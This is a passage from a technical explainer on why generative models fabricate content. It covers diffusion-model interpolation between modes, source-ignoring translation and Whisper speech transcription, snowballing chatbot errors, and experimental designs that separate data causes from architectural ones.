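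The control does not show why the network learned a smoother curve. An ordinary network can represent a steep curve, so the error need not be approximation error. More data helped, which suggests that estimation error contributes, but cleaning the data would not have helped because the training values were all correct.

Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 5,000 simple drawings with three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. About 5% of the generated drawings contained the same shape twice, which never happened in training. In a two-dimensional map of the network's internal activity, drawings with two squares lay between those with one square near the top and those with one near the bottom. The researchers interpret this as confirming that interpolation happens inside the network. This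 evidence is weaker than the true-score control, because such maps can distort distances and the experiment did not replace the network's score.

Their last model was trained on 5,000 clear photographs of hands on a white background, and it still produced hands with missing or extra fingers. This suggests that small or partly hidden hands in training photographs are not the only reason generators draw hands badly. But it does not show that interpolation is the cause, because nobody has a formula for the true score of hands.

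### Correct symbols in impossible combinations

Image generators also produce signs with well-formed letters that don't spell anything. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to networks that generate each symbol mostly from its own part of the image.

The first test used training pictures of 8 or 16 brackets in which the numbers of left and right brackets were both even. The models soon drew clear brackets, but about half of their pictures broke this rule, as one would expect if each bracket were random. With 16 brackets, this continued until the end of training. With 8, the model eventually memorised its training pictures but still broke the rule in 25% of the pictures it drew.

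The second test used pictures of four handwritten digits in a square, where the top two digits had the same sum as the bottom two, as in 2 + 9 = 7 + 4. There are 670 valid combinations, and the researchers kept 200 out of training. A U-Net, a mainly convolutional network, eventually followed the rule in 20.6% of its pictures, and a transformer did so in about 90%. But nearly all of these pictures repeated combinations from training, and fewer than 0.5% of either model's pictures showed a valid new combination.

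Lu and colleagues measured how locally a network works by changing the noisy image slightly and calculating how strongly the output for one digit responded. Their local dependency ratio is the share of this response, measured in squared gradients, that comes from changes in the digit's own area. The ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training for the U-Net, while for the transformer it started high and fell just as the sums became more accurate.

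The bracket rule shows why a network might ignore the other symbols. Any seven of the eight brackets determine the last one, but six give no information about either of the other two, so a network that starts by learning simple relations between pairs has nothing to learn. Lu and colleagues attribute the bias to training because it also appeared in architectures that can use the whole image.

This differs from a gradual transition between two groups because each symbol is sharp and only the combination is wrong. Either could have caused the drawings with two squares.

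### Discarding false samples and sharpening the score

The simplest repair is to generate extra images and discard suspicious ones. Aithal and colleagues found that the model's prediction of the finished sample keeps changing late in generation when that sample will be false. On the simple drawings, discarding samples whose predictions varied more than a set threshold removed 95% of the false images and kept 95% of the valid ones. If 50 of 1,000 drawings were false, this would leave about 2 or 3 false ones and discard about 48 valid ones. On hands, the method removed 80% of the false images and kept 81% of the valid ones. Filtering matters most when the outputs will train another model, because false images would be errors in its training data.

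Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, change the score during generation without retraining the network:

sharpened score = learned score − α × its second derivative

In the two-group example, the score curve bends downwards just to the right of the midpoint, so its second derivative is negative and subtracting it raises the score. The opposite happens on the left, and together these changes make the transition steeper. Near the groups the curve is almost straight, so the subtraction hardly changes it. For images, the researchers estimate the second derivative, or Laplacian, from small random changes to the image.

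On one-dimensional groups, sharpening reduced the number of false samples from 250 to 28 in 100,000. On the simple drawings, repeated shapes fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but blank images rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. The share of good images hardly changed (92.1% before and 92.0% after), so the method mostly replaced plausible false images with obvious failures. This helps someone who wants to avoid fabrication, but it doesn't produce more valid images. The method is also sensitive to its settings, including α.

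Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, instead change training. They first made the score smoother on purpose, either by penalising large parameters more strongly or by using less data. Both changes produced more false samples, which adds to the evidence that smoothness causes them. They then added a training penalty for gentle slopes, with these results for an ordinary diffusion model:

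| Images | False without the penalty | False with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple drawings | 29.5% | 3.0% |
| Hands | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| Four playing cards | 22.4% | 2.3% |
| Chessboards | 71.0% | 56.0% |

The rate for simple drawings without the penalty is much higher than in the other two papers, partly because Bhosale and colleagues also count missing and misplaced shapes. In their second comparison on hands, the rate fell from 11.0% to 5.0%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. When they added the penalty while fine-tuning an existing model, the rate for hands fell only from 25.7% to 19.7%. Chess remains difficult, perhaps because a legal position depends on relations across the whole board.

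Their theoretical argument is a lower bound on the density that a model gives to a point at distance δ from a group of real data:

density ≥ C × exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

C is the lowest density at the group's edge, S is the largest size of the score and L is the score's greatest slope. The bound assumes that the data lie in a finite number of separate, bounded groups and that the score is well behaved around them. A larger L lowers the minimum density between groups, but the actual density can stay well above this minimum. The method increases the slope everywhere because nobody knows where the gaps between groups of real images are. Too strong a penalty increased the number of false images again.

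### When the in-between is valid

A perfectly sharp, exact score would not give a useful generator either, because with a finite set of training images it leads every sample back to one of them. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, point out that a diffusion model can therefore create new images only because it fails to learn this score exactly.

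One theory explains the new images by two restrictions in convolutional networks. Each pixel's change depends only on nearby pixels, and the network treats all positions in the image alike. The model can then combine pieces of different training images into a new one. The theory closely predicted individual outputs of purely convolutional networks, with a median r² of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For networks that also had attention, which links distant parts of an image, the median was about 0.77 on small photographs. The theory also produces images with the wrong number of limbs when each pixel's change depends on too small an area late in generation, so it offers another explanation for extra fingers.

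Interpolation is also useful in Chen's analysis. If the training images lie along a line in a high-dimensional space, a smoother score spreads new samples along the line without moving them off it.

The training values may not show whether the new samples are valid. Values of −1 and 1 could be two examples from a continuous range, such as brightness, or the only two values that exist. The data are the same in either case, and a smooth network fills the gap. More examples help distinguish the two cases, because a continuous range will fill up while a real gap stays empty. With few examples, a method that removes everything from the gaps will also remove valid new images.

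Testing a repair requires measuring both the share of outputs that are false and the share of valid outputs that are new. Lu and colleagues' transformer produced few false outputs, but too few of its valid outputs were new. For chess positions, where a program can check both measures, Bhosale and colleagues report fewer illegal positions and a larger share of legal positions that were absent from the training data.

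### Testing a generator

The tester first checks whether valid outputs must follow a rule that allows nothing in between, such as a fixed number of fingers or the rules for a legal chess position. Without such a rule, samples between the training examples may be what the user wants.

The next step is a toy problem with known groups. The tester chooses the centres and spreads of several normally distributed groups, draws training values from them, and trains a small diffusion model with the same noise schedule and number of steps as the real system. A sample counts as false if it is more than six standard deviations from every centre. In one dimension, a correct sampler would produce about two such samples in a billion.

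The test needs many samples because the errors can be rare. Bhosale and colleagues found a rate of about 0.005% on one-dimensional groups, or one false sample in 20,000, so a test of 10,000 samples would often contain none. If 100,000 samples contain none, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.003%.

The tester then calculates the true score from the formula for the groups and uses it in place of the network, keeping the starting noise and steps the same. If the false samples disappear, the learned score caused them; otherwise the cause is the sampling procedure, for example because its steps are too large. To find out why the learned score is wrong, the tester can put the network back and vary the amount of training data and the strength of regularisation separately. If adding data greatly improves the results, the cause is probably estimation error.

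This substitution is impossible for a large image model, because nobody can write down the distribution of all real photographs. The exact score of the training set is a poor replacement because it removes valid new images as well as false ones. A tester can still generate many images from the same prompt and count violations of a definite rule, such as hands with six fingers or misspelt signs. The local dependency ratio can indicate whether the network coordinates distant parts of the image, and late changes in the predicted image can help identify samples at risk of such errors.

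The toy experiments make mode interpolation a plausible cause of such errors in large models, but they do not show how many of them it causes. With Bhosale and colleagues' penalty, a similarity measure placed 68% of one type of model's ImageNet outputs among real images, up from 56%. The measure cannot show that a particular image is false, and Bhosale and colleagues describe reliable detection in natural images as an open problem.

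## Checking whether the output depends on the input

Unlike an image generator that starts from random numbers, translation software and speech recognisers work from a source, but they sometimes write fluent text that has nothing to do with it. Most of them combine two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source, such as a German sentence or a recording, into lists of numbers. The decoder writes the output one word at a time, using those numbers and the words it has already written. The decoder is therefore a language model with an extra input, and it can produce plausible sentences even if it makes little use of that input.

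### How earlier words can outweigh the source

If x is the source, h the words written so far and y a possible next word, Bayes' rule splits the probability of y into two factors:

p(y | x, h) = p(y | h) × p(x | y, h)/p(x | h)

The first factor is how likely y is given only the earlier words. The second is how much the source changes that likelihood, and it is above 1 if the source fits y better than it fits the possible next words on average.

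Suppose a caller says "Thank you for waiting" and a recogniser has written "Thank you for". Only two words can come next. The earlier words alone give "watching" a probability of 0.9 and "waiting" 0.1, because the training text included many video subtitles. The result depends on how strongly the sound favours "waiting":

| Recording | Evidence for "waiting" over "watching" | Probability of "waiting" |
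|---|---|---|
| Clear | 36 to 1 | 80% |
| Muffled | 4 to 1 | 31% |
| No usable sound | 1 to 1 | 10% |

In the muffled recording, "waiting" scores 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and "watching" scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so "waiting" gets 0.4/1.3, or 31%. The sound favours "waiting", the right word, but not by enough to outweigh the earlier words, which favour "watching".

This would be a sensible guess for a collection of videos in which nine out of ten such sentences ended in "watching", but it is a poor one for phone calls. A network can also get a clear recording wrong if it treats evidence of 36 to 1 as though it were 4 to 1. Real networks compute the probability in one step, not as two separate factors, so nothing guarantees that they weight the source correctly.

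Exposure bias can make this worse. In training, the decoder predicts each word from the correct earlier words, but when generating text it continues from its own. The correct earlier words already contain much of the information in the source, so the decoder can learn to rely on them. If each word has a 1% chance of departing from the source and the decoder never recovers, about 40% of 50-word outputs will depart from it (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395).

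### Translations unrelated to their source

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, described translations that were "completely untethered from the source material". They searched for small changes to a source sentence that produced a drastically different translation. Many common variants of the networks then in use produced these hallucinations, and training on additional, altered examples significantly reduced them. They also found signs of hallucination in the attention weights.

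*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) offers a rival explanation, linking the sensitivity to small changes to a theory that models have to memorise rare training examples. It also shows that certain patterns of noise in the training data can produce unrelated or endlessly repeating translations. Deliberately altered sentences may also be a poor guide to ordinary failures. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier detection methods fell short on hallucinations that had not been deliberately provoked, and that even the probability the model gave its own translation was more informative.

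Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether exposure bias contributes to hallucination. They trained German-to-English transformers on medical texts, then tested them on other medical texts and on four unfamiliar kinds of text (IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles). Native German speakers counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The hallucination rate was 1–2% on medical texts and 33–35% on the others. One model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it", and a verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", which reads like a warning from a medicine leaflet.

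They then continued the training with Minimum Risk Training. The model writes several translations of a training sentence, and a program gives each one a higher penalty the less it overlaps with the correct translation. Training reduces the average penalty, weighted by the probability the model gives each translation. Suppose a good translation has a penalty of 0.3 and a probability of 0.4, and an unrelated one has a penalty of 1 and a probability of 0.6. The average is 0.3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.72. Swapping the two probabilities lowers it to 0.58, so training shifts probability towards the good translation. The model trains on its own words, including its mistakes, which removes the mismatch behind exposure bias.

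The table gives hallucination rates on the unfamiliar texts for one pair of models. Beam size is the number of partial translations the software keeps as it searches for the most probable full translation.

| Beam size | Ordinary training | With Minimum Risk Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |

To find out why a more thorough search gives worse translations, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that the ordinary model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. The model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the probabilities were similar, so an unrelated sentence that stayed in the search past the first few words could catch up in total probability, and a wider search keeps more of these sentences. Minimum Risk Training widened the gap at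 later words.

Exposure bias is therefore part of the explanation, but most of the hallucinations remained after the new training. The new objective also differs from the old one in scoring whole translations, so removing exposure bias may not explain the whole improvement. The main other possible cause is unrepresentative training data, since the same model rarely hallucinated on medical texts. Both causes can act together. When an unfamiliar sentence gives the decoder weak evidence, its reliance on the words it has already produced leads it towards a familiar medical phrase.

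### Early errors that shape later text

Chatbots can also make false claims to support their own mistakes. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of questions for *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer to these questions and then supported it with at least one false claim. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

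For example, a model might say "Yes, 91 is prime" and then explain that no smaller number except 1 divides it. In a new conversation, the same model might correctly confirm that 7 × 13 = 91. Missing knowledge therefore cannot account for the false explanation, although it could still account for the initial "Yes". *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) similarly proposes that earlier wrong text strengthens the model's association with a false continuation.

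The percentages would be less impressive if the models also rejected many of their correct claims, because a model that rejected everything would recognise all its mistakes. The models are also early chatbots, and newer reasoning models usually work through a problem before answering. A tester can still use the finding by copying each claim from a long answer into a new conversation and asking whether it is true. If the model rejects a claim it just made, the text before it in the original conversation probably influenced the claim.

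### Whisper and invented speech

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with a control group and with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

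To find fabrications, the researchers transcribed each recording twice and looked for passages that differed between the two runs and were longer than what the speaker had said. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", the first transcript added a mention of softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one of sticks dipped in egg wash. Manual review confirmed fabrications in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any fabrication that was identical in both runs.

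Of the 312 transcripts with fabrications, 38% contained content the researchers classed as harmful. This included violence (19%), invented names, relationships or illnesses (13%), and text that falsely suggested an authority, such as a video presenter or a website (8%). When one speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller".

Fabrications occurred in 1.7% of recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Speakers with aphasia pause more, and on average 41% of the length of their recordings contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In the researchers' statistical model, a difference of that size raises the odds of a fabrication by about 28%, other things being equal. This link is too weak for long pauses alone to predict which recordings will fail. Among speakers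 with aphasia, the silent share was 42.4% in recordings with fabrications and 40.6% in the others.

Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable fabrications when they ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. But they had selected these recordings because Whisper failed on them, and other systems might fail on different ones. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this problem by running 6,185 recordings through Whisper and the same five services. Again, only Whisper produced fabrications, in at least 0.9% of the recordings. Of the 56 confirmed cases, 53 involved speakers with aphasia. Adding seconds of silence and making other small edits to a subset of recordings caused more fabrications.

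The transcripts in that comparison date from October 2023, and the systems and services have changed since. Whisper improved quickly. In the spring of 2023, 312 of the 374 transcripts of the 187 selected recordings contained fabrications, while in December only 12 of 187 did. Newer recognisers from other developers now show the same fault, so Koenecke and colleagues' suggestion that the problem was specific to OpenAI no longer holds. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, reports that four recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, wrote text for 25% to 36% of recordings that contained only noise.

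### Recognisers that align text with sound

Other recognisers tie each piece of text to a stretch of sound. In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network labels every short slice of the recording with a letter, a word piece or a "blank". The software then merges repeated labels and removes the blanks, so the labels blank, c, c, a, blank, t, t become "cat". A silent recording should produce only blanks, which leave an empty transcript. The network does not receive its earlier output as input, and the output can never have more symbols than the recording has slices. Whisper's decoder has neither restriction, so it can continue a sentence after the speaker has stopped.

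*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two types of recogniser on 8,732 short clips of city noise. Whisper-large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the clips, and a CTC recogniser did so for 13.52%. Much of Whisper's text was trivial. It transcribed 55% of the clips as "so", and only 8.5% of its fabrications were longer than five tokens. The two recognisers had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decoder. The CTC result does show that alignment doesn't fully prevent fabrication.

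Alignment also has drawbacks. CTC predicts each label without using the neighbouring ones, so it is worse at using context to choose between words that sound alike, such as "their" and "there". It also requires the text to follow the order of the sound, which makes it a poor fit for translation between languages with different word orders.

Published rates for Whisper-large-v3 on audio without speech vary widely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), less than half of Wang and colleagues' figure. The rates differ partly because studies count different things as output. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran the model on 42 clips of quiet room noise. It produced words for 61.9% of the clips, but all of them resulted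 in some output, even if only a full stop. The type of sound also matters, since the model produced words for 97% of music clips. Settings may also contribute, because Whisper's own software includes checks that suppress some doubtful output, and not every system running the model uses them.

### Where the fault lies in Whisper

Whisper's encoder appears to distinguish noise from speech, but its decoder often writes text for noise even though it receives this information. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple linear rule applied to the encoder's internal activity could separate inputs that led to fabrications from those that did not. Changing this activity during transcription reduced Whisper-large-v3's fabrication rate on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3%, with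 a small loss of accuracy on speech.

Wang and colleagues studied the decoder, where each layer has 20 attention heads that process the text written so far. They switched off one head number at a time, across all layers, and measured the effect on noise clips. The three worst heads accounted for about three quarters of the fabrications. They then kept all the heads but retrained only these three on 105 hours of noise paired with empty transcripts. The table gives the results and the word error rate on clear speech, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

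| Version of Whisper-large-v3 | Noise clips with any text | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| Three heads retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% |
| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% |

The last version looks perfect on noise but is useless because it no longer transcribes speech. The third version's success shows that the architecture can represent an empty transcript, so approximation error is not the main cause. The fault must lie largely in what the decoder learned to do in training.

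The training data could also explain these inventions, though they explain some more easily than others. Phrases such as "Thanks for watching" resemble video subtitles, and a model trained on captions that appear over closing music can learn to write thanks when nobody is speaking. Wang and colleagues also list Whisper's loosely checked training transcripts among the likely causes. Mismatched captions do not easily explain why the model transcribes air conditioner noise as "so".

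Missing examples in the training data may matter more than errors in it. Zolkepli points out that developers usually cut training recordings to the parts that contain speech, so few examples have an empty transcript as the right answer. Many newer recognisers learn from transcripts produced by Whisper, after a filter has removed its fabrications. The remaining transcripts may all be correct, but the filter also removes the silent recordings from which a new model could learn to output nothing. This argument fits the results on noise, though filtering has some benefit. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that Distil-Whisper, a smaller model trained on filtered transcripts, fabricates less than Whisper on long recordings.

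Adding silent examples to the training data can make a model write less in general, even when someone is speaking. A version of Whisper fine-tuned for Malay, partly on non-speech audio, wrote words for only 9.3% of Zolkepli's clips of non-speech sounds. However, it recovered just 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the original, and wrote nothing for 58% of recordings of repeated speech.

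Zolkepli's remedy is to train the model on noise with an empty transcript and also on synthetic recordings in which a voice actually says the same phrases, such as "thank you for watching". Zolkepli compared 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training included these spoken examples. Including them reduced invented words on real recordings without voices in 31 pairs and improved recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of the real recordings without voices, which Zolkepli had selected because they made a recogniser fail. The test phrases came from the same list as the training phrases, so performance on other phrases may be lower.

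### Models that describe images

A multimodal language model, which Yang and colleagues define as one that writes text from inputs such as images, sound and text, can ignore its source in the same way. If a user asks "What colour is the kettle?" about a photograph of a kitchen without a kettle, the model may answer "silver" because the question and the fact that many kitchens have kettles both make a colour a likely answer. If the user forgot to attach the photograph, every detail of a description is fabricated, and the right response is to point out that there is no image.

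A model can score well on questions about images while making little use of the images. Suppose it answers 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly with the images and 55 without them. Random guessing would give 25, so the wording of the questions and general knowledge account for 30 points, while the images add only 15.

At least three other causes could produce the same wrong answer. The captions in the training data may mention objects that are not in their pictures. The image encoder may lose small details, so the decoder never receives them. The model may also have learned to answer every question about an image, which is another form of the missing refusal option. Asking the same question about pictures with and without a large, obvious kettle helps separate these causes. If the model answers "silver" both for a large red kettle and for no kettle, the loss of small details is an unlikely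 explanation.

### How to run the check

The basic test is to change the input and measure how much the output changes. Different changes should have different effects:

| Change to the input | Expected result | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Blank it, for example with silence or a grey image | No output, or a statement that nothing is there | A fluent transcript or description |
| Replace it with another real input | Output that matches the new input | Much the same output as before |
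| Shuffle its words, sounds or image patches | Output that changes with the order or becomes uncertain | The original output, or an equally fluent one |
| Make a small, harmless change | Almost the same output | Unrelated output |

The tests in the second and fourth rows catch opposite failures. A system that always writes "Thanks for watching" passes the test of small changes but fails when the tester replaces the input. The translation models that Agarwal and colleagues studied responded to a small change with very different text that was unrelated to the source. Most training sets contain nothing like a blank input, so replacing one real input with another is often a fairer test of ordinary use.

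The tester should first run the system twice on each unchanged input. Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper's fabrications varied between runs even at the setting intended to minimise randomness. If 30 of 100 outputs change between identical runs, and 35 change after the tester replaces the inputs, the difference is only weak evidence that the output depends on the input.

A more precise test keeps the output fixed and compares the probability of each word given the real source with its probability given an unrelated one. Suppose a four-word translation has probabilities of 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 with the real source, and 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9 with the unrelated one. The natural logarithms of the ratios are 3.69, 0.13, 0 and 0, so nearly all of the dependence on the source is in the first word. The other three words may complete a common phrase, which is normal. If they include a name,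 a number or a dose, the decoder has probably produced it from patterns learned in training instead of from the source. *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (2026) applies a similar idea to speech by altering short spans of words to measure how much a model relies on the sound.

An output can depend on the input and still be wrong. A speech recogniser that transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" is using the sound but misinterpreting it. The check identifies one cause of fabrication, so a system that passes can still fabricate for other reasons.

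### Repairs that leave the model unchanged

Contrastive decoding increases the influence of the source at the moment of writing. The software computes each word's probability twice, once with the real source and once with the source removed or blanked, and then favours words that the source made more likely:

score(y) = log p(y | x, h) + α × [log p(y | x, h) − log p(y | h)]

With α = 1, this counts the evidence from the source twice. In the muffled recording, the evidence for "waiting" rises from 4:1 to 16:1, and its probability from 31% to 64%. The method needs about twice as much computation and amplifies misleading evidence. If the speaker said "watching" but a crackle made it sound more like "waiting", contrastive decoding would choose the wrong word where ordinary decoding would have chosen the right one. It also cannot help choose between the two words when the recording is silent,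 because the source then favours neither.

The usual fix for silence is a voice activity detector, which removes sections without speech before they reach the recogniser. However, Wang and colleagues report that Silero, a popular detector, was right on only 61% of clips in a collection of everyday sounds, so many noises would still reach Whisper. A stricter setting blocks more noise but can also cut quiet speech, a particular risk for people who speak softly or pause often.

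Another option is to delete known fabrications after transcription. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* compiles a list of Whisper's most common invented phrases to filter out. This filter removes an invented "Thanks for watching" but misses one-off inventions such as the blood-soaked stroller, and it also deletes "Thanks for watching" when a presenter really says it. Any of these repairs therefore needs testing on quiet, brief and repeated speech as well as on noise. Among the five versions of Whisper that Zolkepli compared, those that produced less text from noise also tended to miss more of what people said.

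## Telling structural causes from data causes by experiment

A filter or a new decoding rule can stop a system from fabricating without showing why it fabricated. For example, Whisper writes text for silent recordings, and both its decoder and its training captions are plausible causes. To separate such causes, an experimenter has to change either the data or the model and keep everything else the same.

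### Four experimental designs

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train different models on the same data | Whether the choice of model affects fabrication | Whether cleaner data would also help |
| Train the same model on original and cleaned data | How much fabrication the removed errors caused in that model | Whether the rest comes from missed errors, missing facts or structure |
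| Use synthetic data whose truth is known | Whether fabrication occurs without any false data, and how often | How common the same mechanism is in real systems |
| Replace one component with a perfect one | Whether the failure depends on that component's errors | Why the component makes errors |

The flip-flop experiments, in which a transformer made errors but an LSTM did not, combined the first and third designs. The true-score control for diffusion models is an example of the fourth. A perfect component is usually available only when the truth is known, so the fourth design often depends on the third.

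If cleaning the data sharply reduces fabrication, errors in the data probably contributed to it. If fabrication doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the cause may be structural or the cleaning may have missed the errors that mattered.

### Dialogue datasets full of unsupported claims

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models: Is it the Datasets or the Models?*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) studied chatbots that discuss a supplied passage of text. These chatbots learned from conversations between crowdworkers, who received a passage at each turn and were meant to base their responses on it.

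The study covered three datasets. Wizard of Wikipedia has 82,722 training responses on many topics, with passages of about 27 words. CMU-DoG has 78,136 responses about films, with passages of about 215 words. TopicalChat has 292,215 responses, with about 300 words of facts from Reddit, Wikipedia and news articles.

Two linguists sorted 200 random training responses from each dataset into five categories: fully supported by the passage, hallucinated, partly hallucinated, generic (such as "Sounds good"), and uncooperative (supported by the passage but unsuited to the conversation). They also recorded what each response did, for example whether it disclosed a personal opinion, gave objective information or asked a question. Their agreement on the five categories was between 0.83 and 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

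They labelled 62.0% of the responses in Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.5% in CMU-DoG and 63.9% in TopicalChat as fully or partly hallucinated. Four crowdworkers then labelled 4,000 more responses from Wizard of Wikipedia and put the figure at 74.4%, though their agreement was lower, at 0.75.

These percentages count every response that the passage did not support, even if it was true, so they do not mean that most responses were false. More than half of the hallucinations in each dataset were personal disclosures, which are normal in conversation and count as data errors only because this task requires a chatbot to use nothing but the passage.

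### Why the models fabricated more than their data

Dziri and colleagues next trained three models, GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL, on each dataset, and the same linguists labelled 200 responses from each. DoHA builds on another language model, BART, with separate attention to the passage and the conversation. CTRL is GPT-2 with added control signals that steer it towards objective statements supported by the passage. The table gives the share of responses that were fully or partly hallucinated.

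| Dataset | Human responses | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

A model that exactly reproduced the mix of responses in Wizard of Wikipedia would hallucinate, wholly or partly, in 62% of its responses. GPT-2 did so in 81%. Fully hallucinated responses rose from 19.7% in the human data to 66.0% in GPT-2's output, while partly hallucinated ones fell from 42.3% to 15.2%, so GPT-2 often left out the supported part. Unsupported responses in the dataset can explain why a model learns to hallucinate, but not why it hallucinates more often than the people it learned from.

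Some increases in the table are unreliable, because with 200 responses on each side, a difference of less than about nine points could easily be chance. GPT-2's increases are larger than that on all three datasets, DoHA's only on TopicalChat, and CTRL shows no clear increase on any of them.

The sampling method could produce this amplification even with a perfect model. The researchers used nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable next words until their total probability reaches a limit, here 60%, and discards the rest. Suppose 62% of human responses start with "I" and make a personal claim, and the other 38% start with a fact from the passage. If the model correctly gives "I" a probability of 62%, that word reaches the limit by itself. The software then always chooses it, and personal claims rise from 62% to 100% of responses.

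Dziri and colleagues instead suggest that the most probable response may usually be correct and that sampling during decoding may let in worse ones. They also mention other possible causes, including exposure bias, the training objective's sensitivity to noisy examples, and biases from the internet text used in pretraining. These pretraining biases are also a data cause, but in a different dataset. Dziri and colleagues tested none of these explanations and state that they did not investigate root causes in the models.

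CTRL gives some evidence about the model's role, because it is based on GPT-2 and was trained on the same conversations. On Wizard of Wikipedia, it hallucinated 45 points less often than ordinary GPT-2, but 42% of its responses were uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of human responses. Most of CTRL's uncooperative responses copied large parts of the passage. When the passage defined cinematography, GPT-2 generated a response claiming over 15 years of experience in photography, while CTRL repeated almost the whole definition.

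The models are now old, so their fabrication rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The method is still useful because labelling the training data and the outputs by the same rules can show whether fabrication is more common in a system's outputs than in its training data.

### Why no fixed share belongs to either cause

An engineer might want to know what percentage of fabrications comes from the data and what percentage from the model. In general, no such percentage exists, as an example with invented numbers shows. Models A and B each train once on noisy data and once on clean data:

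| Invented fabrication rates | Noisy data | Clean data | Saved by cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Model B | 25% | 8% | 17 points |
| Saved by changing the model | 15 points | 22 points | |

Replacing model A with model B and cleaning the data lowers the fabrication rate by 32 points, from 40% to 8%. If the engineer cleans the data first, cleaning appears to lower the rate by 10 points and the new model by 22. In the opposite order, the new model lowers it by 15 points and cleaning by 17. If each change had the same effect alone as in combination, model B would fabricate 40 − 10 − 15 = 15% of the time on clean data. The actual rate is 7 points lower because the two changes interact.

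One could split these 7 points equally, crediting cleaning with 13.5 points and the model with 18.5, but this split is a convention and would change with a different pair of models. The remaining 8% also can't be attributed to either change. It might arise because both models share a task that does not allow abstention.

*Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) reports an experiment of this kind. The task was to describe a restaurant from a list of details, such as its name, price range and location. In the dataset, up to 40% of the descriptions omitted a detail or added one. The researchers used a program to correct the lists instead of rewriting the descriptions. If the list placed a café by the river but the description placed it in the city centre, the program changed the location in the list to match.

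They trained two models on both versions. TGen is a standard encoder-decoder with attention, and SC-LSTM uses a learned gate to control when it mentions each detail. The error rate is the number of added, omitted and wrong details divided by the number of details in the lists.

| Model | Original data | Cleaned data | Saved by cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-LSTM | 31.51% | 29.37% | 2.14 points |
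| TGen | 15.94% | 0.97% | 14.97 points |
| Saved by changing the model | 15.57 points | 28.40 points | |

Someone who tested only TGen would conclude that the data caused nearly all the errors, but someone who tested only SC-LSTM would conclude that the data hardly mattered. Dušek and colleagues suspect that SC-LSTM performed poorly because it depends on placeholders for specific values, which were hard to use with this dataset.

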